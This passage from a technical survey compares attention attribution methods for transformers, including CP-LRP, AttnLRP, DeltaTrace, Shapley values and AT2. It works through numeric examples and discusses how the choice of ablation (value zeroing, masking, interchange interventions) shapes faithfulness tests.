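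In the example head with u = (1, 0), the output has relevance 0.7, which the two rules divide as follows:

| Source token | CP-LRP, value | AttnLRP, value | AttnLRP, score |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0 | 0 | −0.52 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0.70 | 0.35 | −0.23 |

CP-LRP keeps all 0.7 of the relevance. AttnLRP sends 0.35 into the softmax and gets −0.23 out, which, added to the other 0.35, leaves a total of 0.12. Arras and colleagues explain that the softmax gives positive weights even when every score is zero, so one can attribute the missing relevance to a bias in that layer.

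AttnLRP's individual relevance values also depend on the arbitrary zero point of the attention scores, because the method multiplies by the score. Adding 1 to every score leaves the attention weights, the head's output and the total relevance unchanged, but S's relevance goes from −0.52 to −0.73 and D's from 0 to −0.02. Value vectors have a similarly arbitrary zero point in the fixed-weight split.

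Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026), in *HiLRP*, measured how much relevance is lost in vision transformers, which treat patches of an image as tokens. CP-LRP kept 0.82 of the relevance, while expanding the softmax as AttnLRP does kept 0.29. They therefore built their method on CP-LRP, and they describe the softmax expansion as a heuristic that sharpens the picture. However, on the standard model ViT-B, the softmax expansion was better at locating the object the model had recognized.

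The choice of method depends on what the relevance is for. A map that sums to the logit shows how much of the logit each patch accounts for, and CP-LRP comes closer to producing such a map. But it conserves relevance by ignoring the effect of the attention scores, so a higher total is not evidence that it credited the right patches.

Losses of this kind also build up with depth. In LTP, the softmax expansion loses about 2.3% of the credit in each layer, which would total 74% over the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B if the losses simply added. Jantsch and colleagues found an average gap of 73% between the sum of the input scores and the logit. For gradients multiplied by the input, the gap was 101%.

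Total relevance can also be far from the logit while the highest-scoring pixel still lies inside the object. Nishankar and colleagues applied AttnLRP to five vision models that have layers for which it has no rules. The total was zero in four of them and 3.08 times the logit in the fifth, but the highest-scoring pixel lay inside the object for 80 to 98% of images. They trace the zeros to normalization layers. Scaling up the input to such a layer doesn't change its output, so the gradient along the input is zero, and input times gradient sums to zero over the layer. Their own method corrects this, but its totals at the pixels were still only 0.13 to 0.77 times the logit.

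### Comparing two runs

The methods so far estimate the effect of a score from one run, whereas *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares two runs. One uses the original prompt, and the other uses a reference in which an end-of-sequence token replaces every token to be explained. The model's response is the same in both runs. DeltaTrace divides the difference in the response's log probability among the replaced tokens, so that the parts sum exactly to the measured difference.

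Within an attention head, the method starts from an identity. Write a and a′ for a weight in the two runs, and v and v′ for a value vector. The change in output is

Σ_j ½ (a_j + a′_j) (v′_j − v_j) + Σ_j (a′_j − a_j) ½ (v_j + v′_j)

Each term in the first sum is a mean weight times a change in value, and each term in the second is a mean value times a change in weight. This is the three-term replacement formula with its joint term split equally between value and weight. Liang and colleagues justify the equal split by averaging over the two orders in which the changes could happen.

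In the earlier replacement for B, its weight rose from 0.20 to 0.50 and its value changed from (2, 0) to (0, 2). The value part is 0.35 × (−2, 2) = (−0.7, 0.7). The weight part includes the losses of C and D:

0.30 × (1, 1) − 0.056 × (2, 0) − 0.019 × (0, 4) = (0.19, 0.22)

Together they give (−0.51, 0.92), the full change in the output.

DeltaTrace next passes the weight part back to the scores. It needs a slope that is right for the whole change, not only near one of the runs. For each source it computes the logarithmic mean of the two weights,

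ℓ_j = (a′_j − a_j) / (ln a′_j − ln a_j)

which always lies between them. The credit for a change in score is then

ℓ_j (u · v̄_j − c) × (s′_j − s_j)

where v̄_j is the mean of the two value vectors, and c is the average of u · v̄ over all sources, weighted by ℓ. The formula resembles the score gradient, with ℓ_j in place of a_j and c in place of the projected head output. But it is exact, however large the change. Along the first coordinate, ℓ is 0.33 for B and c is 0.59, so B's score gets 0.33 × (1 − 0.59) × 1.39 = 0.19, the entire weight part. Although part of this comes from C losing weight, C's own score gets no credit because it didn't change. The softmax rule thus assigns redistribution to the token whose score caused it.

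The rule needs finite scores in both runs, so the reference run has to replace tokens rather than mask them by setting their scores to minus infinity. The sum of the tokens' parts equals the effect of replacing all the chosen tokens together, but a single token's part isn't the effect of replacing that token alone. Splitting the joint term equally is a convention.

Liang and colleagues tested DeltaTrace on 13 retrieval and reasoning tasks with Qwen3-8B. They masked the highest-ranked tokens step by step and measured the area under the curve of the response's score, where lower is better. DeltaTrace had the lowest area of seven methods on 10 tasks. It beat AttnLRP on 12, including math problems, where it scored 0.23 against 0.37. The exception was the task with eight queried keys, where DeltaTrace scored 0.43 and AttnLRP scored 0.38.

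The masking test uses the same end-of-sequence token as DeltaTrace's reference, which favors DeltaTrace. A second test avoids this by checking whether the top-ranked tokens include the evidence that annotators marked. On four tasks that follow a variable through a chain of assignments, DeltaTrace recovered 88% of the evidence on average and AttnLRP 79%. On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several passages, AttnLRP was ahead by one question out of 48. These tests compare complete methods, so they don't separate the benefit of crediting weight changes from the benefit of using a second run.

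### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they are used to divide a payoff among players who earned it together. The players join one at a time, and a player's Shapley value is the change in the payoff when it joins, averaged over all possible orders. The values sum to the full payoff, and a player who never changes the payoff gets zero. For attention, the players are usually tokens.

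*Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2021) proves that raw attention weights cannot be Shapley values when some tokens receive more attention than others. Suppose they were. Shapley values sum to the payoff, so the payoff has to be the total attention. Each position that attends to others assigns weights that sum to one, so adding it to any group raises the payoff by exactly one, and its Shapley value is one regardless of how much attention it receives. An input embedding attends to nothing, and adding or removing it never changes the total because its weight goes to the other tokens, so its Shapley value is zero. But some input embedding must receive attention, which contradicts the assumption.

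The proof depends on the softmax redistributing weight when a token is removed. If the weights stayed fixed, each token would change the total by its own weight in every order, and the raw weights of one destination would be Shapley values. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky make this kind of assumption for attention flow. They calculate the flow once for the full set of tokens and don't recalculate it for smaller groups, which is why attention flows qualify as Shapley values for tokens in the same layer, with the total flow as the payoff. The result therefore reflects how tokens are removed more than which of the two scores explains the model better.

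Shapley values differ from leave-one-out effects because they average a token's effect over every order in which the tokens can be added. Removing one token from the full text corresponds only to the orders in which that token is added last, which are 1/n of all orders for n tokens. Two redundant tokens may each have no leave-one-out effect, but each still gets credit in the orders where it comes before the other.

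In a small example, a head attends to a sink with weight 0.75 and value 0, and to a token B with weight 0.25 and value 4, so its output is 1. Masking a token makes the softmax redistribute its weight to the tokens that remain. The output is 0 with the sink alone, 4 with B alone, and 1 with both. We set it to 0 when both are masked.

| Order | Change when the sink joins | Change when B joins |
|---|---|---|
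| Sink first, then B | 0 | 1 |
| B first, then the sink | −3 | 4 |
| Average | −1.5 | 2.5 |

The Shapley values are −1.5 for the sink and 2.5 for B, and the fixed-weight split gives 0 and 1. Both pairs sum to the output. The score gradients are −0.75 and 0.75. All three are correct calculations on the same head. The sink's Shapley value is negative because the sink takes attention weight from B. B's Shapley value exceeds the output because it includes what B would contribute without the sink.

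For a single head, the recorded weights and values are enough to compute the output for every subset of source tokens without running the model again. But the number of subsets doubles with each extra token, so researchers sample random orders of the tokens instead. To get reference attributions for whole vision models, Nishankar and colleagues sampled 64 random orders of the image segments for each image. HiLRP, which freezes the attention weights, had rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.53 with this reference on three models.

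The value of the empty set is harder to choose, because a softmax over no tokens is undefined. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky follow the usual convention and set it to zero. As with the zero point of the value vectors, one could equally use the head's average output over many texts.

If the empty set gives e instead of 0, the two Shapley values become −1.5 − e/2 and 2.5 − e/2, which sum to 1 − e. If e is the plain average of the two value vectors, which is 2, the sink gets −2.5 and B gets 1.5. The difference between the tokens is always 4, so e doesn't affect their ranking, but it changes their sizes and can change their signs. With n tokens, each value shifts by e/n. In a long text this hardly affects any single token, although the sum still changes by e.

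## Choosing the ablation to test an attribution against

Researchers usually check an attribution by removing the tokens it ranks highest and measuring how much the model's output changes. ALTI, DecompX and AttriCoT all scored well on tests of this kind. But different ways of removing a token hold different parts of the computation fixed, and an attribution method that holds the same parts fixed as the test does has an advantage that may have little to do with how well it explains the model.

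### When the test repeats the method

Value zeroing removes exactly the weighted value that the fixed-weight split assigns to a token. Scoring the split by value zeroing at the same head therefore gives perfect agreement whatever the head does, which shows only that the code works.

Masking gives a different verdict. For the example head, the table compares the size of each token's attribution with the size of the change when a researcher removes it:

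| Source token | Split, norm of a_j v_j | Score gradient, norm of a_j (v_j − z) | Change after value zeroing | Change after masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0 | 0.44 | 0 | 1.09 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The split's rank correlation is 1 with value zeroing and −0.2 with masking, because the sink S has the smallest effect under value zeroing and the largest under masking. The score gradient's correlation is −0.2 with value zeroing and 1 with masking, so which method scores better depends on the ablation.

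Some tests would miss the problem with S. Many of them remove only the top-ranked tokens and measure how far one number, such as a logit, falls. Along the direction (1, 0), the split ranks B and C highest, and masking either one lowers the output more than masking any other token. The split gives S a score of zero, although masking S raises the output by 1.05. A test that stops after the top two tokens never masks S. Correlating all four scores with all four masking effects would reveal the error, since the correlation is 0.75 instead of 1.

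Tests on a whole model aren't circular in this exact sense, because the later layers recompute their attention after the removal, but the details of the removal still matter. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, point out that comprehensiveness and sufficiency treat all the top-ranked tokens alike, so a method gets the same score whether it gives its top token 90% of the credit or 30%. They propose randomly masking parts of each token's vector in proportion to the token's importance, so that the test uses the sizes of the scores as well as their order. They report that this favors the more faithful methods more consistently. But erasing part of a token's vector changes both its attention score and its value, so the test can't show which of the two the attribution got wrong.

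*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) demonstrates the problem for circuits, the small sets of components proposed to explain a behavior. The usual test ablates everything outside the circuit and measures how much of the behavior survives. For the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small, replacing the other components' activations with those from a different prompt gave lower scores than replacing them with an average over many prompts. The difference was statistically significant when whole components were ablated, but not when the connections between them were. The score with averages also rose steadily as more prompts were included.

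### Relevance propagation against leave-one-out effects

You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, tested attributions against masking in full BERT-base models fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of short sentences (SST) and entire movie reviews (IMDB). They masked one token at a time in the model's attention and recorded the change in the predicted class's logit. For each text, they correlated these leave-one-out effects with an attribution's scores, then averaged the correlations over the dataset.

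They also removed tokens step by step, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least relevant, and measured the gap between the two resulting curves. A larger gap means the attribution better separates important from unimportant tokens.

| Method | SST, correlation | SST, gap | IMDB, correlation | IMDB, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
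| Rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out effects themselves | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

On SST, CP-LRP, which treats the attention weights as constants, agreed with masking much better than AttnLRP did. On IMDB the two methods were nearly equal. CP-LRP's results are surprising because masking redistributes attention weight in every layer, and CP-LRP does not account for this.

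Redistribution may matter little for most tokens in these models, or it may matter but AttnLRP may attribute it so inaccurately that ignoring it works better. You et al. favor the second explanation. They argue that the softmax spreads weight evenly even when the scores carry no information, and that AttnLRP's linear approximation fails for a change as large as removing a token. AttnLRP's dependence on the arbitrary zero point of the scores could add to the error. But the experiment compares two propagation rules and doesn't measure redistribution, so its results don't show which explanation is right.

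Switching from AttnLRP to CP-LRP also drops two rules at once, the softmax rule and the rule that gives half of a product's relevance to each factor. You et al. show that the half-and-half rule causes problems even without a softmax. For example, if a network computes 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 as (2 × 3) × 4, the rule gives 12 to the 4 and 6 to each of the others. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), the 2 gets 12 and the others get 6 each. Setting any one of the three numbers to zero lowers the result by 24 in both networks.

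Attention without a softmax is also a product of three matrices, which a program can multiply in either order. The researchers built both versions with the same weights and trained them to recognize handwritten digits. The two networks compute the same function, but AttnLRP's scores for them had a correlation of only 0.79. Those scores had correlations of 0.07 and −0.07 with leave-one-out effects. Integrated gradients gave identical scores for both networks, but these had a correlation of −0.37 with the leave-one-out effects, so consistency alone doesn't make an attribution accurate.

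You et al. applied CP-LRP's rule, which holds attention weights constant, in some layers and AttnLRP's rule in the rest to find where constant weights help. On SST, using constant weights only in layers 7 to 12 raised the correlation to 0.55, slightly above the 0.52 for all twelve layers. Using them only in layers 1 to 6 gave 0.29. They conclude that AttnLRP's softmax rule does the most harm in the middle and later layers. The IMDB results don't support this for the last layers. On IMDB, constant weights in the first seven to nine layers gave the highest correlation, 0.30, while constant weights in only the last two layers lowered the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20.

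On SST, AttnLRP scores slightly higher than CP-LRP in the removal test (0.83 against 0.79). This reversal is too small to mean much, because changing the rule in a single layer moved the score between 0.74 and 0.93.

The leave-one-out effects in the last row of the table are exact, yet they did worse on the removal test than CP-LRP did, and on IMDB their gap was less than half as large as CP-LRP's. This is probably because the removal test takes out many tokens together, and the separate effects of masking tokens don't add up to their joint effect. The mismatch is greater on IMDB, because the researchers measured leave-one-out effects for single tokens but removed blocks of 16. Even a perfect method may not produce a ranking that is best on both tests.

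All of these figures come from BERT and a toy network. You et al. also caution that masking may give the model inputs unlike any in its training data.

### Replacing with zeros or with another input

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) compares attribution methods under two ablations, ranking model components such as attention heads, feedforward blocks and neurons rather than source tokens. The paper's method learns a score for each component. Each training step draws a random number k, keeps the k highest-scoring components almost unchanged, and moves the others toward their activations on a different input. It then adjusts the scores so that the model keeps its original answer.

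In their main tests, Arora and colleagues replaced the low-ranked components' activations with those from the other input, an operation called an interchange intervention. Expected Gradients, a version of integrated gradients that samples random points on the path between the two inputs, was one of the strong methods. When they used zeros instead of the other input's activations, the strong gradient methods did much worse, and AttnLRP did much better than Expected Gradients. They show this comparison in a plot but don't explain the change.

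The two ablations give different results when every component is ablated. If all the activations come from the other input, the model gives the other input's answer, so it almost never prefers the original one. If they are all zero, the model has no information about either input and prefers the original answer about half the time. The researchers rescaled one of their measures to correct for this. If a head promotes names whatever the input, an interchange intervention on it between two name-completion prompts has no effect, but setting its output to zero could have a large one.

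Their own method did well under both ablations, but they trained it separately for each. In another experiment, they trained some versions by replacing the components outside the top k and others by replacing the top k. Each kind did better on the test that matched its training, which they call unsurprising. The choice of test also partly determines the outcome when nothing is trained.

### A test that removes nothing

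One way to avoid choosing an ablation is to test whether an attribution helps another model. Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, did this with eight methods, including value zeroing and raw attention weights. They ran each method on two trained translation models, Marian-MT and mBART, to get one map per sentence pair, with a score for each source word and each English word. They then trained a smaller translation model from scratch on 220,000 sentence pairs, combining the maps with its attention scores before the softmax.

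The table shows translation quality with the encoder's attention scores multiplied by the maps. Quality is in BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, and higher is better.

| Source of the maps | Language | No map | Integrated gradients | Raw attention | Value zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marian-MT | German | 25.8 | 35.4 | 45.8 | 45.8 |
| Marian-MT | French | 27.0 | 40.1 | 55.8 | 54.1 |
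| Marian-MT | Arabic | 40.7 | 54.2 | 66.4 | 68.7 |
| mBART | German | 26.1 | 28.8 | 39.0 | 51.4 |
| mBART | French | 27.1 | 37.5 | 59.7 | 63.0 |
| mBART | Arabic | 40.7 | 53.5 | 73.4 | 74.4 |

Value zeroing and raw attention were about equally useful for Marian-MT, and value zeroing was better for mBART. The difference was much larger when the maps were added to the scores instead of multiplied. Adding mBART's German maps gave 25.0 with raw attention, below the model with no map, and 43.4 with value zeroing. Nourbakhsh and colleagues attribute this to mBART's raw attention putting high values on the last source token. That looks like an attention sink, which value zeroing would score low if the token's value vector adds little.

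These gains are poor evidence that value zeroing describes the translation models faithfully. The researchers computed the maps from the reference translation and also gave them to the new model at test time, so it had information about the answer. They therefore treat the BLEU scores only as a relative measure.

The test also favors maps that resemble attention, because the maps enter through the attention scores. The researchers trained another network to reproduce the maps, and the maps whose top three source words it reproduced best also helped translation most. Adding a map to cross-attention rarely helped, even though the decoder reads the source sentence there. Multiplying by the German value-zeroing maps from Marian-MT in cross-attention lowered BLEU from 25.8 to 24.7.

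### Learning which heads to trust

Masking can also supply the data for an attribution method. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) introduces AT2, which is meant to predict the effect of removing part of a prompt without running the model again for each part. AT2 learns one coefficient for each attention head. To score a source, it multiplies the attention weight that the response puts on the source in each head by that head's coefficient, then sums over all heads.

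To learn the coefficients, they ran 32 random ablations on each of 2,000 examples, about 64,000 runs of the model. Each ablation removed each source with probability one half by masking it in all layers and heads. They started with equal coefficients, which is equivalent to averaging the attention weights, and adjusted them until the scores predicted the measured changes in the response's probability as well as possible.

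An appendix describes the ablation differently, as setting the attention scores of removed tokens to zero. Taken literally, this isn't masking, because a score of zero still adds exp(0) = 1 to the softmax denominator. In the example head, S would still have a weight of 1/9.

The evaluation of AT2 covered Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The two measures were the fall in the response's log probability after removing the five top-ranked sources, and the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of removing random sets of sources. AT2 beat both the plain average of the attention weights and a gradient method. It did about as well as linear models fitted to many ablations of each example, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention did badly. Coefficients learned from a general dataset worked about as well as ones learned from the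 task itself. Once trained, AT2 took less than half the time of a single forward pass.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used it to drop the less important passages from questions in HotpotQA. This improved the model's answers more than dropping passages chosen by averaged attention or by a linear model fitted to 32 ablations.

AT2's results suggest that raw attention weights contain information about the effects of masking, but that some heads' weights contain much more than others'. For example, when Phi-3.5-mini answered a question about a football kicker's shortest field goal, a head in layer 19 attended to the three distances that the response mentioned, while two other heads attended to seemingly unrelated text. Averaging across heads mixes the useful head's weights with those of the others.

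AT2's success doesn't show that attention weights are reliable within a single head. One coefficient per head can't correct for differences between value vectors, so if AT2 scored the tokens of the example head, S would still get three times B's score. The tests barely check for this problem, because their sources were parts of the supplied context or of the model's written-out reasoning, which don't include the start token, the usual sink.

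Because AT2 is trained on random ablations, its scores also differ from leave-one-out effects. If two sentences in the prompt state the same fact, half of the ablations that remove one also remove the other, so AT2 gives credit to both even if removing either alone would change nothing.

### Matching the ablation to the question

"How much does token j matter?" can mean several things, and each meaning calls for its own ablation.

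| Question | What to use | Reason | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did this head read from j? | The fixed-weight split or value zeroing | Both isolate a_j v_j, the part of the output that j supplied | No credit for a token that matters only by holding attention weight |
| Would this head manage without j? | Attention masking | The softmax gives j's weight to the remaining tokens | A token with a duplicate looks unimportant, and a sink can look more important than any token that supplies content |
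| What would other text have done? | Counterfactual replacement | The score and the value change together, as they would with real text | The answer depends on the chosen replacement |
| Does the whole model need j? | Deleting or replacing j in the input | Every later layer responds to the change | Later layers can compensate and hide j's role |

For a single head, the fixed-weight decomposition is enough. Value zeroing is worth the extra computation when the claim concerns the whole layer, because it also includes the effect of the feedforward layer.

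Masking is most useful on groups of tokens. In the earlier example with ten mentions of one name, masking one mention barely changes the output, but masking all ten takes it to zero. For a sink, it helps to report value zeroing as well, to show that the token itself supplies nothing. If the ratio ‖m_j‖ / ‖v_j‖ is well below one, the choice between the two ablations hardly matters.

One substitute isn't enough for counterfactual replacement. The two earlier replacements for B, in the same head, changed the second coordinate of the output by 0.02 and 0.93. Trying several substitutes shows how much of the effect comes from B and how much from the substitute.

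In a whole model, a small effect from removing something is weak evidence that the model didn't use it. Arora and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on the name-completion task, where head 6 in layer 9 belongs to the circuit that Wang and colleagues identified. AttnLRP and Matryoshka attribution both rank this head high, but replacing components one at a time ranks it among the lowest. Other heads may compensate when only this head is replaced, though Arora and colleagues didn't test this. A researcher who suspects that another head is compensating can remove both heads together. Repeating the run with the later attention patterns frozen shows how much of the effect depends on later heads changing where they attend.
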